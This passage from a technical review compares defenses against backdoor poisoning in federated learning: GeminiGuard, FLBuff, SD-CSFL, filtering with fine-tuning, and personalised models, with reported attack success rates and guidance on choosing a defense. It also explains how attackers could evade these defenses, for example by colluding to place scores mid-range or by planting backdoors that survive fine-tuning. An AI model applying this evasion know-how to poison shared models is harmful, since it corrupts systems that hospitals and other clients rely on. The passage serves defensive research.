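A server with some clean data can run it through each client's model and compare the models' internal activity. GeminiGuard, which Lyu and colleagues propose in *Two Heads Are Better than One*, first groups models with similar weights and removes those far from every group. It then runs 50 examples through the remaining models and compares their activity in several layers. Models that behave more like the others get more weight in the aggregate.

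When each client held two classes of CIFAR-10, the optimised-trigger attack IBA succeeded 0.18% of the time against GeminiGuard and more than 10% of the time against the other defenses. All these rates are surprisingly low, given how well optimised triggers worked in *BackFed* even before any poisoning. The attack was probably weaker in this test, so the 0.18% rate is not good evidence that GeminiGuard stops optimised triggers in general.

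The first step can also miss attackers that form a tight cluster, because they lie close to that cluster's centre. The defense must then rely on the comparison of activity to detect them.

FLBuff, from Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Buffer is All You Need*, learns the difference between honest and malicious models from examples. The server prepares a labelled set of both and trains a second network, an encoder, on the activity in the models' next-to-last layer. For two honest models with encodings $b_i$ and $b_j$ and malicious ones with encodings $m_z$, the loss is

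$$L_{ij} = -\log \frac{e^{b_i \cdot b_j/\tau}}{e^{b_i \cdot b_j/\tau} + \sum_z e^{b_i \cdot m_z/\tau}}$$

The constant $\tau$ sets how sensitive the loss is to differences. Minimising the loss draws the honest encodings together and pushes the malicious ones away, which leaves a gap between the two groups.

The encoder was trained on a single fixed-trigger attack on IID data. It still kept the attack success rate below 1.5% against four attacks, none of which used an optimised trigger, on four datasets and five kinds of non-IID data. An attacker who knew the defense and imitated honest activity reached a success rate of at most 1.9%.

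FLBuff assumes that differences in data spread honest updates a little in every direction, while a backdoor moves malicious updates a long way in one direction. This may be true of a large, varied group of clients, but it isn't true of the cancer centre, whose data also push its update a long way in one direction.

### Putting a limit on false rejections

In *SD-CSFL*, Alharbi, Kerim and colleagues try to bound the number of honest clients that a filter rejects. The server generates synthetic images, runs them through each client's model, and measures how uncertain the predictions are. It then ranks the clients by this score and rejects a share of $\delta/2$ at each end.

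If honest clients are approximately exchangeable, the chance of rejecting an honest client in a given round is guaranteed to be at most $\delta$, whatever the distribution of the scores. Honest clients are exchangeable if swapping them would not change the joint distribution of their scores, so each is equally likely to rank first or last.

Clients with different data are not exchangeable, so the guarantee for each client fails. Suppose ten hospitals use $\delta = 0.2$, so the server rejects the hospitals with the lowest and highest scores in every round. If one of them is a cancer centre that always has the highest score, the server always rejects it, even though the overall rejection rate is still 20%. Separate cut-offs for groups of similar clients would help the cancer centre only if there were other clients like it.

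Attackers can break the bound even when honest clients are exchangeable, because the cut-offs depend on everyone's scores. Alharbi and colleagues used $\delta = 0.60$ and 30 clients, so the server keeps the 12 scores in the middle. If 12 attackers get their scores into the middle, the server rejects all 18 honest clients. With a malicious share of $\rho$, the worst-case share of honest clients rejected is $\delta/(1-\rho)$ instead of $\delta$. To do this, attackers would have to estimate the honest clients' scores, but the synthetic images are public and attackers can easily calculate their own scores.

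A limit of 60% is also very loose. As written, the rule rejects 60% of clients in every round, whether or not there is an attack, but the reported rejection rates are lower. At Dir(0.5) with 40% of clients malicious, Alharbi and colleagues report that the server caught every attacker and rejected 20% of honest clients, or 52% of all clients. With $\delta = 0.25$, their figures imply 29%. Until someone explains the difference, the measured rates are weak support for the guarantee.

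### Filtering first and fine-tuning afterwards

Fenaux and colleagues combine a filter with a repair step. Their argument starts from the distance $D$ between the average honest update and the average malicious one. A filter stops attacks that move far from the honest updates, say those with $D > D_{\text{filter}}$. Further training on clean data removes weak backdoors, say those with $D < D_{\text{tune}}$. An attacker who faces both needs

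$$D_{\text{tune}} \leq D \leq D_{\text{filter}}$$

and has no room at all if $D_{\text{tune}}$ is larger than $D_{\text{filter}}$. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pairs of defenses achieve this. Uneven data should make it harder, because a filter has to tolerate larger distances when honest updates spread out.

For the repair step, the server trains the combined model on 2,000 clean examples, about 4% of the training data, with a varying learning rate and a limit on the size of each gradient. At Dir(0.5) on CIFAR-10, with 20 clients and the same fully informed attacker, the results were:

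| Filter | Attackers needed to defeat the filter alone | ASR with fine-tuning, 8 attackers | Accuracy with fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLAME | 4 | 12.6% | 70.1% |
| Krum | 1 | 19.9% | 73.3% |
| Multi-metrics | 2 | 37.9% | 74.3% |

This is the most demanding attacker that any of these defenses faced, and 40% of the clients were malicious. Fenaux and colleagues call all three combinations undefeated, but they appear to count an attack as successful only above 50%. At an ASR of 37.9%, the backdoor still works on more than a third of triggered inputs.

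The attacks targeted the filters but not the fine-tuning. Fenaux and colleagues reply that the best attack on the filter must also be the best on the combination, because both depend on the distance $D$. That holds only if $D$ is all that matters. Two backdoors with the same $D$ may differ in how well they survive fine-tuning, and an attacker with similar data could simulate the fine-tuning and keep the more durable one. The tests also left out optimised triggers such as A3FL and IBA.

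Fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on IID data with eight attackers, by about five points with FLAME and four with Krum. It can't restore what minority clients lost to the filter unless the server's own data cover their cases. A class that makes up 1% of the data would have about 20 examples among the server's 2,000.

Norm clipping followed by fine-tuning was weaker. On IID data, four attackers defeated it with an attack success rate of 67.9%, while a single attacker defeated clipping without fine-tuning. It is still useful to know about because neither step requires the server to have access to individual updates.

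### Giving each client its own model

Ye and colleagues recommend personalised models where clients' data differ strongly. In one common version, client $i$ keeps a private model $v$ that fits its own data but stays near the shared model $w$:

$$\min_v\; L_i(v) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|v - w\|^2$$

With $\lambda = 0$ the client trains alone, and a very large $\lambda$ gives it the shared model.

This helps an honest client that the server rejects. In the earlier one-parameter example, the shared value ended at 0 because the server always rejected the tenth client. If that client's loss is $\frac{1}{2}(v-1)^2$, its private value is $1/(1+\lambda)$, or 0.91 for $\lambda = 0.1$. The other nine clients still learn nothing from the tenth, so if it is the only hospital that sees a rare lesion, patients at the other hospitals don't benefit from its data.

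Private training protects against a backdoor only where fitting the client's own data counteracts it. If changing a parameter has no effect on the client's loss, the formula leaves that parameter exactly at the shared value, including any change an attacker made to it.

In practice, private training often erases hand-made triggers. *Bad-PFL* (2025) attributes this to the triggers being unlike anything in the clients' data, and instead builds its trigger from natural features of the target class. Honest clients then reinforce the backdoor when they train on their own examples. The attack worked against several kinds of personalised learning, including systems with added defenses. BapFL also succeeded in a personalised system. So personalisation doesn't replace a defense against backdoors, although it is a good way to limit the harm of filtering.

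### Requirements and first choices

All these defenses require access to each client's update, except bucketing, clipping with fine-tuning, and personalised models. Bucketing can use secure aggregation if each group is summed separately, though a sum over two clients hides little. The next table covers the other practical differences.

| Defense | Clean data at the server | Main extra work | Source of the evidence | Attacker who knew the defense |
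| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bucketing | None | Very little | Several teams, mostly on accuracy | Defeated median of means with 2 of 20 clients |
| BoBa | Optional, 60 examples | Comparing pairs of clients | Its designers | Two attempts failed |
| AlignIns | None | Comparing signs and directions | Its designers and a rival team | Attack designed but not run by Fenaux and colleagues |
| FedDAB | None | Extra training work for clients, stored histories | Its designers | None among the four main attacks |
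| GeminiGuard | 50 examples | Running them through every model | Its designers | Its designers report that it held |
| FLBuff | A small set, plus labelled malicious updates | Training the encoder | Its designers | At most 1.9% |
| SD-CSFL | Synthetic images, about 14,500 for CIFAR-10 | 19 seconds per round, against 37 for FLAME | Its designers | None of the five attacks targets its scores |
| Filter and fine-tuning | 2,000 examples | Up to 100 passes over them | Its designers | 12.6% to 37.9% at Dir(0.5) |
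| Personalised models | None | Extra training for clients | Several teams | Bad-PFL and BapFL succeeded |

GeminiGuard and FLBuff have a data requirement that is easier to meet because they can use public images from a similar dataset. They are candidates for further testing, but another team needs to confirm their very low ASRs before an operator makes either one a first choice. The choices below are starting points for the tuning procedure described earlier. In them, "mild" means roughly Dir(0.5) or above.

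| Conditions | Reasonable first choice | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secure aggregation, no clean server data | Clipping by clients, with range proofs | Repeated updates of ordinary size |
| Secure aggregation, clean server data | Clipping, then fine-tuning | Defeated by 4 of 20 clients on IID data |
| Visible updates, clean server data, mild label differences | Krum or FLAME, then fine-tuning | Optimised triggers untested, minority clients still lose out |
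| Visible updates, no clean server data, mild differences, about 20 or more clients per round | AlignIns | Independent test only at Dir(1.0) |
| Visible updates, strong differences, many clients per round, several clients for each label | BoBa, or FedDAB if the same clients return | Little evidence beyond the designers' own tests |
| Few clients per round and strong differences, or a client with data that nobody else has | Clipping, personalised models, and a human check of suspicious clients | Impractical for anonymous phones |
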